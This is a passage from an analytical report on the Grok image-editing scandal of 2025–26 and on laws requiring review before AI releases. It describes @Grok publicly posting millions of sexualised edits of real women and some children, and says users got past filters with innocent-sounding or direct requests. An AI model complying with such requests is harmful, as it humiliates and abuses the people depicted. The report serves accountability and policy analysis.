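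The total harm in cases like these depends on how many bad outputs reach people before the rollback. That number is roughly the hourly rate at full release, multiplied by the share of traffic that receives the change and the number of hours it stays live. If a change produces 100 hateful replies an hour at full release, releasing it to everybody for 16 hours would produce 1,600, while releasing it to 5% of traffic for two hours would produce ten. Staged rollout and monitoring account for the whole difference, but only testing before release could have prevented the remaining ten replies.

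An operator can therefore release a change to answer length quickly and undo it if it causes problems. It should test much more carefully before changing how a chatbot replies to hostile strangers in public, or before adding a feature like X's "Edit Image" button, because the pictures it produces can remain after the feature is removed.

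## Grok's image tools: which checks were missing and what followed

X introduced its "Edit Image" button after sixteen months of smaller launches. At each one, X or xAI could have considered what people would do with photographs of strangers. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada gave the dates of these launches in findings published in June 2026, relying mainly on what X Corp. and xAI told investigators.

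### From Aurora to the "Edit Image" button

Grok began generating images in August 2024, using another company's model and only inside X. That December, xAI introduced its own model, Aurora, and offered it on Grok's separate app and website too. In March 2025 the public @Grok account began making images from written requests, and about a month later it could also edit photographs. People on X could then have a stranger's photograph altered and the result posted in a public thread.

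In July 2025, xAI replaced Aurora with Grok Imagine, which was better at preserving a person's face when editing a picture. Any photo editor needs this ability, but it also makes a fake nude recognisable as a particular woman. In August, xAI added a "Spicy Mode" for adult content on Grok's own site, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates algorithms.

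The button appeared on 23 and 24 December. Clicking it took the user to Grok's website, where the edited picture stayed private unless the user shared it. Most of the pictures that caused the outcry came instead from @Grok, which had been editing photographs since the spring. The Commissioner still thought the button had increased the risk. It probably did so mainly by showing users, under every picture on X, that they could edit it.

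X and xAI say they learned on 28 December that people were using Grok to make non-consensual sexual images, and began investigating that day. The @Grok account posted an apology the same day for a sexualised picture of two girls, but a chatbot may apologise just because a user asks it to, so the post is poor evidence of what anyone at xAI knew.

On 31 December, Elon Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. @Grok had posted 311,762 images in the previous nine days, and it posted more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December, about fourteen times as many (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*). The button had been live for most of the earlier period, so Musk's publicity, or the craze he had joined, seems to have driven @Grok's surge more than the button did. However, these counts leave out any pictures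 that people made with the button and posted themselves.

On 8 January, xAI stopped @Grok from answering requests for sexualised images of identifiable people and, with X, limited the account's image generation to paying users. xAI told the Commissioner that on 14 January it extended the restriction on sexualised images to Grok's other versions.

### What the companies had assessed

The best evidence of missing review is the Commissioner's account of the privacy impact assessments, because it relies on submissions from the companies, which had every reason to present their preparations favourably. X had assessed Aurora but did not update the assessment to cover Grok Imagine until March 2026, eight months after Grok Imagine launched and two months after the scandal. xAI had assessed Grok in general, but not @Grok, where pictures are public by default.

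xAI did consider deliberate misuse. It acknowledged in its assessment that people could use Grok to make realistic images for sexual exploitation or blackmail. Its main answer, apart from its existing safeguards, was to limit how many requests people could make without logging in. Most abusers would then need an account, which xAI could close. This makes some sense for a website that anybody can visit, but none for @Grok, because people need an X account to summon it in the first place.

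xAI rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes (realistic fake images of people) a "low" risk, given its safeguards. According to the Commissioner, it had not considered that a large number of users might make them. A risk can be low for each user and still be very high for the product. If one user in a thousand tried to undress somebody each day, a service with 10 million daily users would have to stop 10,000 attempts a day.

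xAI said its safeguards included filters on prompts and outputs, and hash lists of known CSAM, which an edited photograph would not match. It gave the example of classifiers that looked for key words such as "child", but these can't detect that an uploaded photograph shows a child if the user doesn't mention it. When xAI replied to the Commissioner's preliminary findings, it was still developing a system that would take the context of a prompt into account.

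The companies said that "adversarial users" had got round these safeguards with innocent-sounding words, but AI Forensics says that simple, direct requests worked. A worker on Grok's image generator gave Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin a similar account for their Washington Post investigation, *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*. The worker had often seen requests to undress people since the spring of 2025, and estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of them. The companies' account could also be true, since some users may have disguised their requests needlessly or after xAI had tightened a filter. But if direct requests worked nine times in ten, a tester who tried two would have had a 99% chance of finding the fault.

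The Commissioner's investigation concerned privacy law, so it dealt with consent, risk assessments and safeguards. It did not establish whether xAI red-teamed the editing tool, whether a second engineer read the code for the button, or who approved any of the launches. X said it had carried out a security assessment when it integrated Grok into its network. Most of what outsiders know about the other checks comes from former employees.

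### What former employees describe

Siddiqui and colleagues interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI, some of them anonymously, and obtained internal documents. Two people said that xAI's safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025, while OpenAI had dozens of people on similar teams. This is indirect evidence, because the team's job was to prevent major harms, such as people using Grok to build cyberweapons, and a much larger team with the same job might not have examined a photo editor either.

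According to two people, X's safety staff repeatedly warned management in meetings and messages that the AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities. The staff also struggled to find out which team at xAI to contact. *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’*, a CNN report by Gold, cites sources who similarly said that X's safety team had little or no oversight of what Grok posted. If these accounts are right, X's safety staff recognised the danger but couldn't change or stop a product that X's sister company ran.

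In June 2025, a post on X about Grok complying with requests to undress women in photographs also drew public attention, receiving more than 27 million views. By December, the companies had six months of evidence from their own live product, which was enough to predict what an easier editing tool would lead to.

Three senior employees with safety responsibilities announced in early December that they were leaving. Gold identifies them as the head of product safety and the leaders of the reasoning safety and model behaviour teams. A month earlier, The Information had reported that X had laid off half of an engineering team that worked partly on trust and safety. These departures removed some of the people most likely to object to the button, though nobody has said publicly that any of them reviewed or tried to stop it.

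The most quoted claims come from two anonymous former employees who spoke to The Verge for *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* (Field, 2026). One said that xAI had let its safety team go, and that its models now received little or no safety review apart from "basic filters" for things like CSAM. The same person said that xAI made many release decisions in a company-wide group chat that included Musk. This is almost the only public description of how xAI approves a launch. A group chat can record who agreed to a release, so it could count as a crude form of sign-off, but it is a bad place to weigh a privacy assessment or test results.

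The other former employee told Field that engineers immediately "push to prod", meaning they make a change live for users, and that for a long time there was no human review. The employee most likely meant that no second engineer had to read and approve a change, since the comment was about engineers making changes live. The employee could also have meant that no manager or committee had to sign off a release, but is unlikely to have meant that nobody looked at Grok's outputs, because Siddiqui and colleagues report that xAI had hundreds of "AI tutors" who labelled them.

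The most likely reading of the former employee's remark also conflicts somewhat with xAI's account. After the unauthorised change to Grok's prompt in May 2025, the company said that an employee had bypassed its existing code review. The former employee may have been describing an earlier period, or changes to something other than the prompt. Because the remark gives no dates, it doesn't show whether anyone reviewed the "Edit Image" button.

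The accounts from the Post, CNN and The Verge all describe a company with few safety staff and little patience for them. These accounts may not be fully independent, because reporters may have interviewed some of the same people. They may also lean towards criticism, because employees who leave unhappily are more likely to talk. Musk, xAI and X did not respond to the Post's detailed questions, and CNN received an automated email reading "Legacy Media Lies". After the scandal, xAI advertised new safety jobs, including one for building models to detect abusive content.

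### Conflicting accounts of Musk's role

Devin Kim, an engineer who joined xAI in 2024 and sued the company in June 2026, blames co-founder Jimmy Ba rather than Musk. According to Reuters' *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*, Kim says that Musk expected xAI to carry out appropriate safety tests, but that Ba flouted those instructions and refused to introduce the safeguards Kim wanted. Kim says Ba fired him in September 2025, just before Kim was due to give company leaders a presentation on AI safety. Ba led xAI's research and safety efforts until he left in February 2026, according to *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026).

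CNN's source described Musk as the obstacle, saying he had long been unhappy about "over-censoring" and had complained about restrictions on Grok Imagine at a meeting shortly before the scandal. One of The Verge's sources said Musk wanted the model to be "more unhinged" and regarded safety as a kind of censorship.

These accounts may concern different kinds of safety. Kim complained, among other things, about the risk that Grok would help people obtain weapons of mass destruction. Musk could have wanted tests for that risk and still opposed limits on sexual images. He may also have given general instructions about safety and then rewarded people for speed, which could have led employees to sincerely disagree about what he wanted.

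Kim's suit is fairly weak evidence about the image tools. eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns* notes that no court has tested the claims, and Kim left three months before X introduced the button. But he was at xAI when it launched image editing on @Grok and replaced Aurora with Grok Imagine, so evidence from the case may show whether anyone proposed tests for those launches.

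### How many images @Grok posted, and of what

The two best-known estimates of the number of sexualised images are 1.8 million and 3 million. They differ mainly because they are based on different definitions.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that studies online hate and disinformation, randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that @Grok posted in 11 days. It used AI to help classify them and counted 12,995 (65%) as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Applying that share to the total gives about 3 million sexualised images. CCDH counted an image as sexualised if it showed anyone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual.

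Conger and colleagues at The New York Times counted only sexual images of women. They used one AI model to find pictures of women among 525,000 images and another to judge whether those pictures were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of all images, or 1.8 million of the 4.4 million posted in nine days, were sexual images of women.

*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), published by AI Forensics, was the earliest of these studies. Bouchaud collected 20,000 images and used one of Google's Gemini models to judge whether each showed a person in "minimal attire", such as underwear or a bikini. A manual check of 100 images gave similar proportions, though a check of that size could easily miss an error of several percentage points.

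| Study | Images from | Images examined | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 | Anyone in minimal attire | 53% |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 | Anyone sexualised, including in swimwear | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | 525,000 | Sexualised women | At least 41% |

The results agree more closely than the headline numbers do. Bouchaud found that 81% of the images with minimal attire showed women. Those images made up 53% of the total, so 43% of all images showed women in minimal attire, close to the 41% in The New York Times. This agreement is useful because Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over its research on hate speech. A judge dismissed the case, and Musk appealed.

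The estimates for children are less certain. CCDH identified 101 sexualised images of children in its sample. Each sampled image represents about 231 images in the total, which gives CCDH's estimate of more than 23,000. The plausible range is about 19,000 to 28,000 from sampling error alone, without accounting for mistakes in judging age.

Bouchaud's often-quoted figure of 2% refers to images of anyone who appeared to be 18 or younger, whatever they were wearing. Bouchaud checked these by hand and found 30 that showed girls or young women in minimal attire, or 0.15% of the sample. Applied to 4.6 million images, that rate would give about 7,000, or more than 600 a day. The gap between this and CCDH's figure of 23,000 is too large to be due to chance. CCDH's broader definition could explain part of it, as could a change in what people requested once the craze had spread.

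None of the studies measured how many images were non-consensual. Their definitions would also cover a model advertising her own work, or a man who asked for a joke picture of himself. The detection company Copyleaks, cited by CNN, said some of the earliest requests may have come from adult performers promoting themselves. But 95% of the posts that tagged @Grok were replies, nearly all of them to somebody else. Those posts include every kind of request, even ordinary questions, so they can't be used to count non-consensual images, but it seems unlikely that most of the women had agreed.

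The studies also cover only @Grok's public posts. Pictures that people made on Grok's own site could be more explicit, and xAI told the Commissioner that it had no reliable way to count harmful deepfakes there. That count is another missing check, because without it a company can't tell when violations have passed the limit for withdrawing a product. The Internet Watch Foundation found illegal images of topless girls on a dark-web forum, where users said they had made them with Grok, according to NBC News' *Dark web users cite Grok as tool for making 'criminal imagery'* (2026). The users could have been wrong or lying, but if they were right, all of these estimates would leave out some of the worst images.

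### What the January restrictions achieved

By 13 and 14 January, fewer than 10% of the images that AI Forensics sampled from @Grok showed people in minimal attire, down from about half. The total number of images had also fallen. Verified users had made 22% of @Grok's images before the restriction to paying users, and they made nearly all of them afterwards. If those users kept making as many images as before, there would have been 22 images for every 100 made earlier, and the number showing people in minimal attire would have fallen from 53 to about 2, a 96% reduction.

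This is a rough estimate. Some people may have subscribed to keep using the tool, and others may have lost interest or moved to Grok's website. The restriction to paying users and the block on sexualised images also began on the same day, so their effects are hard to separate. But limiting access would not by itself have changed the kind of images people requested, unless paying users had very different tastes. The fall from half to a tenth therefore suggests that the block caused much of it.

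X made a more modest claim in March 2026, when it told the Commissioner that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by approximately half. The Commissioner was unimpressed because X did not give the original total, and half of several million images is still a large number. Perhaps X used a wider definition or an earlier starting point, or was detecting a larger share of violations than before. Nobody outside the company can tell which without the original numbers.

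xAI's reports to NCMEC went up. After more than 135,000 in the whole of 2025, it had sent over 127,000 more by 22 April 2026, according to Fernández. That is roughly 370 a day in 2025 and 1,130 a day in 2026. The increase might reflect more abuse, but xAI had also improved its detection and was repairing its earlier reports. The reports are not limited to pictures that Grok generated, either. They are therefore a poor measure of whether the January filters worked.

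Outside tests showed that the filters were incomplete. According to Conger and colleagues, @Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis after mid-January but still put women into leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that rates media for families, reported in *Grok and @grok on X* that on 15 January testers found it "relatively easy" to get revealing deepfakes from Grok with a free account.

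The evidence about Grok's own app and website is contradictory. xAI told the Commissioner that it had applied the same restrictions there on 14 January. Eight days later, the New York Times reported that the restrictions did not cover the app or the website, and the Washington Post found that people in the United States could still make such images in the app. Geography may partly explain the difference, because X had announced that it would block images of real people in revealing clothing only where they were illegal, and that xAI would do the same in the app. xAI's statement to the Canadian regulator and the Post's finding in the United States could therefore both be accurate.

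Problems continued into the summer. NBC reported on similar material in April, and X replied that it prohibited users from making non-consensual explicit deepfakes. In June, WIRED examined hundreds of public links on Grok's site and found dozens of sexualised images and videos of famous women, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. xAI removed them after WIRED asked. The site hides each picture's date, so some may predate the January filters. When WIRED tried problematic requests on competing products, ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude refused them, while Gemini refused one but complied with another.

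The researchers who criticised Grok also told WIRED that the new filters seemed to have reduced the undressing of real people, and users of deepfake forums had complained about the filters. These complaints are encouraging because people trying to misuse a tool have no reason to exaggerate how well its safeguards work. WIRED's search shows that harmful images still existed in June, but it doesn't show how common they were.

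Canada's Privacy Commissioner recommended that the companies suspend Grok Imagine until they could show that it was safe. They refused, saying that their new safeguards made a suspension unnecessary. Those safeguards included better detection of minors and of requests to alter clothing, and an end to free image generation in one part of Grok's site. The Commissioner considered their effectiveness unproven but had no power to order a suspension (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes*, 2026). The companies did agree to annual audits by an outside firm and quarterly reports with statistics.

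### How much the missing checks explain

Missing review is a good explanation for why Grok would undress real people in images at all. It explains the scale less well, because that also required a permissive policy, automatic publication, a famous promoter and a slow response.

The main rival explanation is that xAI wanted a sexual product. Siddiqui and colleagues describe a waiver, sent to staff in the spring of 2025, asking them to accept working with sexual material. xAI had previously told people on several teams to skip such material so the model would not learn to make it, but it dropped that rule by the summer. Musk was pressing staff to increase the time people spent with Grok. In a lawsuit filed in November 2026, Virginia's attorney general argued that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature" (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made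 with AI*). SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, has warned investors that Grok's more permissive modes carry a higher risk of non-consensual imagery.

A company can allow sexual content without allowing sexual images of real people. Musk's stated policy was that Grok could show the naked upper bodies of "imaginary adult humans", and xAI's rules banned pornographic depictions of real people and any sexualisation of children. Many requests to edit images of real people are also easy to identify, because the user has supplied a photograph. xAI could have kept its Spicy Mode for invented adults and refused to remove clothes from anyone in an uploaded picture. A competent reviewer might have proposed this rule early on.

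The Commissioner concluded that the companies could have built a safer tool from the start at a comparable cost. The speed of the repair supports this view. Within about two weeks of starting its investigation, xAI had made changes that coincided with a very large fall in sexualised images on X. The changes evidently did not need a scientific breakthrough. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told CNN that software can check whether an image shows a child and make the model more cautious, but that such checks use more computing, slow down the answers and block some harmless requests. xAI accepted these drawbacks in January, after the harm had occurred.

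A review might still have failed if the reviewers had only applied xAI's written rules. Many of the images in the three studies showed people in swimwear or underwear, which a tester might not have classed as pornographic. It was mid-January before X announced a ban on edits that put real people into revealing clothing. Testing would therefore have caught the nudity and the images of children more reliably than the bikini images. A privacy impact assessment had a better chance of catching the bikini images, because assessors are supposed to start by asking how the product could harm the person in the photograph.

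Reviewers outside the product team would also have needed the power to keep @Grok from editing strangers' photographs until it passed the tests. X's safety staff reportedly identified the problem, but management did not act, so more people giving the same warning would have changed little.

Automatic posting did a different kind of damage because @Grok published its picture directly under the victim's post. A user of an ordinary "nudify" app has to save the picture and decide to publish it. Other users could also learn from each reply that the trick worked. Experts on online harassment told The New York Times that the public setting and the scale set this episode apart. The newspaper compared it with one of the largest deepfake forums, which hosted 43,000 sexual videos at its peak in 2023. During the surge, @Grok posted more than 43,000 sexualised images of women every six hours on average,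 though the comparison is loose because videos take more effort than pictures.

Sending edited photographs only to the person who requested them would have prevented much of the public humiliation, even with the same model and filters. People could still have made the images and posted them by hand. The abuse would also have been harder to notice, since researchers could count @Grok's images only because they were public. Private generation therefore needs stronger monitoring by the company, and xAI could not say how many harmful images its private service had made.

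X and xAI say they were investigating from 28 December, yet they took 11 days to introduce the main restrictions. During the surge, @Grok posted about 490,000 images a day, including, on The New York Times's cautious estimate, 200,000 sexualised images of women. In July, when @Grok praised Hitler, xAI had switched off the account's replies within a day. Switching off image editing on 1 January would probably have prevented most of the images covered by the CCDH and New York Times estimates, whatever mistakes xAI had made before launch. X nevertheless wrote in its updated privacy assessment that the episode "evidences the effectiveness" of its incident response.

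The companies had a commercial reason to hesitate. Grok's daily downloads in the first 19 days of January were 72% higher than in December, and it climbed dozens of places into the top ten free apps on Apple's US store. X's head of product boasted of record engagement in early January. The people deciding whether to switch off the feature were looking at some of the best usage figures they had ever had, though this doesn't prove that anybody delayed the fix on purpose.

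SpaceXSI, the SpaceX subsidiary that now runs Grok, says that users deliberately broke its rules and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards", according to Silverman, and that it acted promptly to tighten its protections. The companies told the Commissioner that users bear "primary responsibility" for what they generate. The Commissioner replied that the companies were also accountable for the pictures because they had built the tool, hosted it and offered it as part of their business.

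Pursuing individual users is a poor substitute for a tool that refuses, though people who asked for these images do deserve blame and some committed crimes. In July 2026, xAI sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children, according to *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (Moon, 2026). Bouchaud's 20,000 images came from about 8,500 users, an average of between two and three each. The sample was incomplete, so the true average was probably higher, but a company that bans each user after the second image has still published two images for every account it closes.

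## Laws that require a review before release

Canada's Privacy Commissioner recommended suspending Grok Imagine after the tool had been live for almost a year. Some other laws impose duties before a company releases or changes a product. Most of these duties require the company to assess the risks and address them, but it can launch without official approval. A duty to get permission is stricter. For example, a drug company cannot sell a new medicine until a regulator has approved it.

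The main duties that apply to generative AI have very different triggers, and only China's works much like a duty to get permission.

| Law | Trigger | What the company must do or write | Who receives it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | A very large platform plans a function likely to have a critical impact on its risks | Assess the risks and take effective measures | European Commission | 6% of worldwide turnover |
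| UK Online Safety Act | A regulated service plans a significant change | Update its written risk assessment and take proportionate measures | Ofcom, if it asks | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater |
| EU AI Act, ban on undressing tools | A provider supplies a tool that could foreseeably make CSAM or NCII | Have safeguards that reliably prevent it | Nobody | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, usually whichever is higher |
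| EU AI Act, most capable models | A developer releases a model with "systemic risk" | Test the model, assess its risks and document both | The Commission's AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | A large developer releases a new or substantially changed frontier model | Publish a report that summarises its risk assessments | The public | $1 million per violation |
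| China's Interim Measures | A provider plans a public service that could sway public opinion | Pass a security assessment and file the service | Cyberspace Administration of China | Suspension of the service, and fines under other laws |

### Duties triggered by a new feature

The Digital Services Act puts its heaviest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including X. Every year they must assess how their services could spread illegal content or cause other serious harm. They must also make an "ad hoc" assessment before deploying a function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), this duty includes sending the Commission a report before deployment.

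The UK's Online Safety Act covers many more services, including small ones. A company must assess the risk that people in the UK will see illegal content on its service, and must update the assessment before making any significant change, as Ofcom (2026) explained in January. The Act treats an AI-generated image that users share on a platform like a picture made by a person, according to the law firm Katten's guide, *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms* (2026).

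These triggers suit image tools because they cover changes to the service as well as the model. The British duty to assess illegal content took effect on 16 March 2025, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). @Grok became able to edit photographs about a month later. X had at least three occasions after the duty began to consider updating its assessment: when the editing began, when Grok Imagine replaced Aurora, and when the "Edit Image" button appeared.

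The weakness of both laws is that the company is the first to decide whether a change is big enough to require a new assessment. xAI told the Canadian Commissioner that @Grok was merely another way to reach existing services. A platform that reasons this way will not write a new assessment, and without one, the regulator may not learn of the feature until the public does.

Even if a company writes an assessment, the regulator can reject it as inadequate, and the Digital Services Act also requires the company to act on the risks. On 3 December 2026, the Commission issued preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta had identified this risk in its annual reports but had not properly assessed its severity or likelihood, had paid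 too little attention to the scammers' known tactics, and had not taken effective measures against them. The Commission had opened its proceedings in April 2024, so it took more than two and a half years to reach findings that Meta can still contest.

### The Commission's case against X

The Commission opened its Grok investigation on 26 January 2026. It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its platform, and whether X sent the required report before deploying them.

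Jones (2026) reported in *EU opens probe into Musk's Grok chatbot* that a senior Commission official saw grounds to believe X had made no ad hoc assessment. X responded by referring to its 14 January statement, which described new restrictions on image editing. The official welcomed those changes but said they did not resolve every problem. X's reply also didn't address the complaint that it had made no assessment, because changes made in January are not evidence of what X had considered before the launch.

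By early December 2026 the Commission had not announced a decision in the Grok case. MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reported in July that the Commission had approved X's plan for complying with the Act, but this apparently did not settle the case. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) still described the investigation as a test to come.

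Vergnolle examined X's three annual risk reports and found that none of them assessed Grok. In one report, X called CSAM a "highly adversarial area" but classed its spread as a "low risk item". xAI had also rated sexualised deepfakes a low risk in its own privacy assessment.

Vergnolle argues that X had to assess every version of Grok, even if another company ran it, because each was either part of X's service or a "related system". This argument is strongest for @Grok, because the account posted its pictures in X's own threads, and weaker for Grok's separate website. The Commission's decision on this point will matter to other platforms too. If platforms didn't have to assess features run by sister companies, they could avoid an awkward assessment by moving the feature to a subsidiary.

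### Ofcom's case, and why it leaves out xAI

Ofcom moved faster at first. It contacted X on 5 January, gave it four days to explain itself, and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. But in October it was still gathering evidence and had issued no provisional finding.

By then Ofcom had also narrowed the case. It had found that some users could reach age-restricted pornography on X without proving they were adults. X fixed the fault, which was not directly related to the reports about Grok, and Ofcom set aside X's duties to protect children without ruling on whether X had met them. Ofcom is now concentrating on illegal content, including CSAM and NCII. It planned to give another update before the end of the year.

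The investigation covers X but not xAI, although xAI made the image model. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the Online Safety Act regulates services where users share content with one another, search services, and services that publish pornography. X's duties apply when @Grok posts a picture in a thread on X, because other users can see it. But somebody can make the same picture alone on Grok's website, without involving other users or necessarily searching the web. Ofcom therefore said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images on the standalone service.

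The only duty that might still apply is poorly suited to this harm. Providers of chatbots that can generate pornography must check users' ages, and Ofcom was considering whether to investigate xAI over that duty. An age check would keep a 15-year-old from using the tool, but it would not protect a woman whose adult colleague wants to undress her in a photograph. Ofcom had already fined an undressing site under the Act for lacking proper age checks.

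Other British laws cover some of the gap. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, opened an investigation into X and xAI in February, partly to find out whether they had built in safeguards against harmful edits. Since 6 February it has been a crime to create or request an intimate image of someone without their consent. In October, the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave police guidance on new offences aimed at undressing tools. These offences may deter people from building such tools, but they don't give Ofcom a reason to read an assessment of Grok's website before xAI changes it.

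### The EU ban on tools that undress people

The newest rule, an EU ban on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, depends on whether the safeguards work. Lawmakers added it to the AI Act in July, and it began to apply on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026).

*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the ban's wording, which forbids a provider from supplying a system whose intended purpose is to make this material. The ban also covers a general image editor if two conditions are met: the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse. @Grok as it was in 2025 would probably have met the first condition. The worker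 on Grok's image generator who spoke to the Washington Post said that about 90% of requests to undress people succeeded.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) explains in its preamble what makes safeguards adequate. They must match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material, taking account of foreseeable attempts to bypass them. Its examples include cleaning training data and filtering prompts and outputs. A provider that has never tested its filters would struggle to demonstrate this, so in practice the ban requires testing, though not a report.

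But "sufficiently" has no numerical threshold, so lawyers could argue either way on whether blocking 99% of abusive requests counts as reliable prevention. The Commission's guidelines may help, but they were still a draft when the ban began. The draft is open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

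The ban would also miss many of the pictures that caused the outcry over Grok in January. For adults, it covers realistic images of sexual activity or of listed intimate parts, such as the genitals, exposed buttocks and bare female breasts. It excludes partial nudity that reveals none of these, so it doesn't cover an edit that puts a clothed stranger into an ordinary bikini, or the "ready for the beach" fault in the Restyle example. Lawmakers kept the definition narrow because they wanted to leave room for clothes-fitting apps and had to justify limiting free expression.

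Testers get some help. The ban on CSAM systems makes an exception for red teaming, though only where national law already provides a defence.

The rule also applies to providers outside the EU, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It is less clear how it will be enforced against them. The AI Office and national authorities started enforcing the AI Act in August, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). But in June a national regulator had told Tech Policy Press that nobody had fully settled how to divide the work on the new ban, as reported in *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear*. On 3 December, people in the EU could still reach nine of the ten most popular undressing sites, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans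 AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The ban had begun only the day before, so this is stronger evidence that the sites did not withdraw voluntarily than that enforcement has failed.

The fines may not do much to deter such sites. A large company can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, whichever is higher, but Jarovsky points out that the limit for small and medium-sized companies is whichever is lower. An undressing site with a turnover of €2 million would risk at most €140,000. The fines are a more serious threat to a company like SpaceX, because 7% of turnover exceeds €35 million once turnover passes €500 million.

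### Rules for the most capable models

The AI Act also sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The strictest duties apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must test these models, including with adversarial prompts, and assess and reduce the risks.

A code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to comply with the Act. A developer that signs it writes a framework for managing risk and then a report on each model explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable. It gives the report to the AI Office around the time of release. The code also calls for outside evaluation, with exceptions. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, but the Act binds both companies.

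The code calls for a substantive argument backed by tests. The AI Office can demand more information or restrict a model on the market, but developers don't need its approval to launch one. Every signatory must examine four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. CSAM and NCII appear only among the wider risks that a developer should consider, and many image models may use too little computing to reach the threshold.

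The Act requires a conformity assessment, a formal check against its rules, before the sale of "high-risk" systems such as some tools for hiring or policing. Developers carry out many of these checks themselves. The law that introduced the undressing ban also postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Those requirements would not cover an ordinary photo editor, which is not on the high-risk list.

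California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers frontier models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and, by the time they release a new or substantially modified model, a report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outsiders in those assessments. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state.

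SB 53 requires documents more than checks, and it sets no level of safety that a model must reach. It penalises companies for making false statements about catastrophic risk and for failing to follow their own frameworks, which gives the voluntary frameworks some legal force. However, a company can reduce its risk of penalties by promising less in its framework. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is only 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that faces the main duties.

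The law's definition of catastrophic risk, like OpenAI's definition of severe harm, covers only very large single incidents. The law's threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. Grok's images fall outside this definition, so a developer could accurately summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk without mentioning photo editing.

### Permission in China

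China's Interim Measures on generative AI have applied since August 2023. A provider whose public service could influence opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file the service with the authorities. In practice, the provider waits for the regulator to accept the filing before opening the service to the public. The Cyberspace Administration had accepted filings for 302 services by the end of 2024.

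To meet a technical standard from 2024, a model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of test questions. It must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The limit on wrong refusals is a good idea, because it prevents a provider from passing by refusing everything. The European and American laws have no such limit. The thresholds aren't very demanding, since a service could pass while fulfilling one abusive request in 20.

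The same procedure enforces political censorship. The first group of content that the standard forbids is violations of "core socialist values", which include criticism of the political system as well as obscenity. This is a strong argument against giving officials a general power to approve chatbots, since they could use it to block politically inconvenient products as well as dangerous ones. A power limited to tools that edit photographs of real people would be harder to abuse, because it would give officials much less control over what chatbots tell their users.

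An official who approved Aurora in December 2024 would have examined a model that could not yet edit strangers' photographs in public threads. To catch the later changes to Grok's image editing, a permission rule would need to apply to new functions, as the trigger in the Digital Services Act does.

Regulators would also need enough staff to review the changes. Meta carries out tens of thousands of risk reviews a year. If 1% of 30,000 changes needed official approval and each took one official a week, Meta alone would occupy six or seven officials full time. That is affordable, but the delay to each launch might cost companies more than the officials' salaries. As a middle course, lawmakers could require a company to submit its assessment and wait, say, 30 days, during which the regulator may object. The current EU and British duties include no such waiting period, so a regulator that reads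 an alarming assessment may already be too late to stop the release.

### The Oregon and Virginia lawsuits

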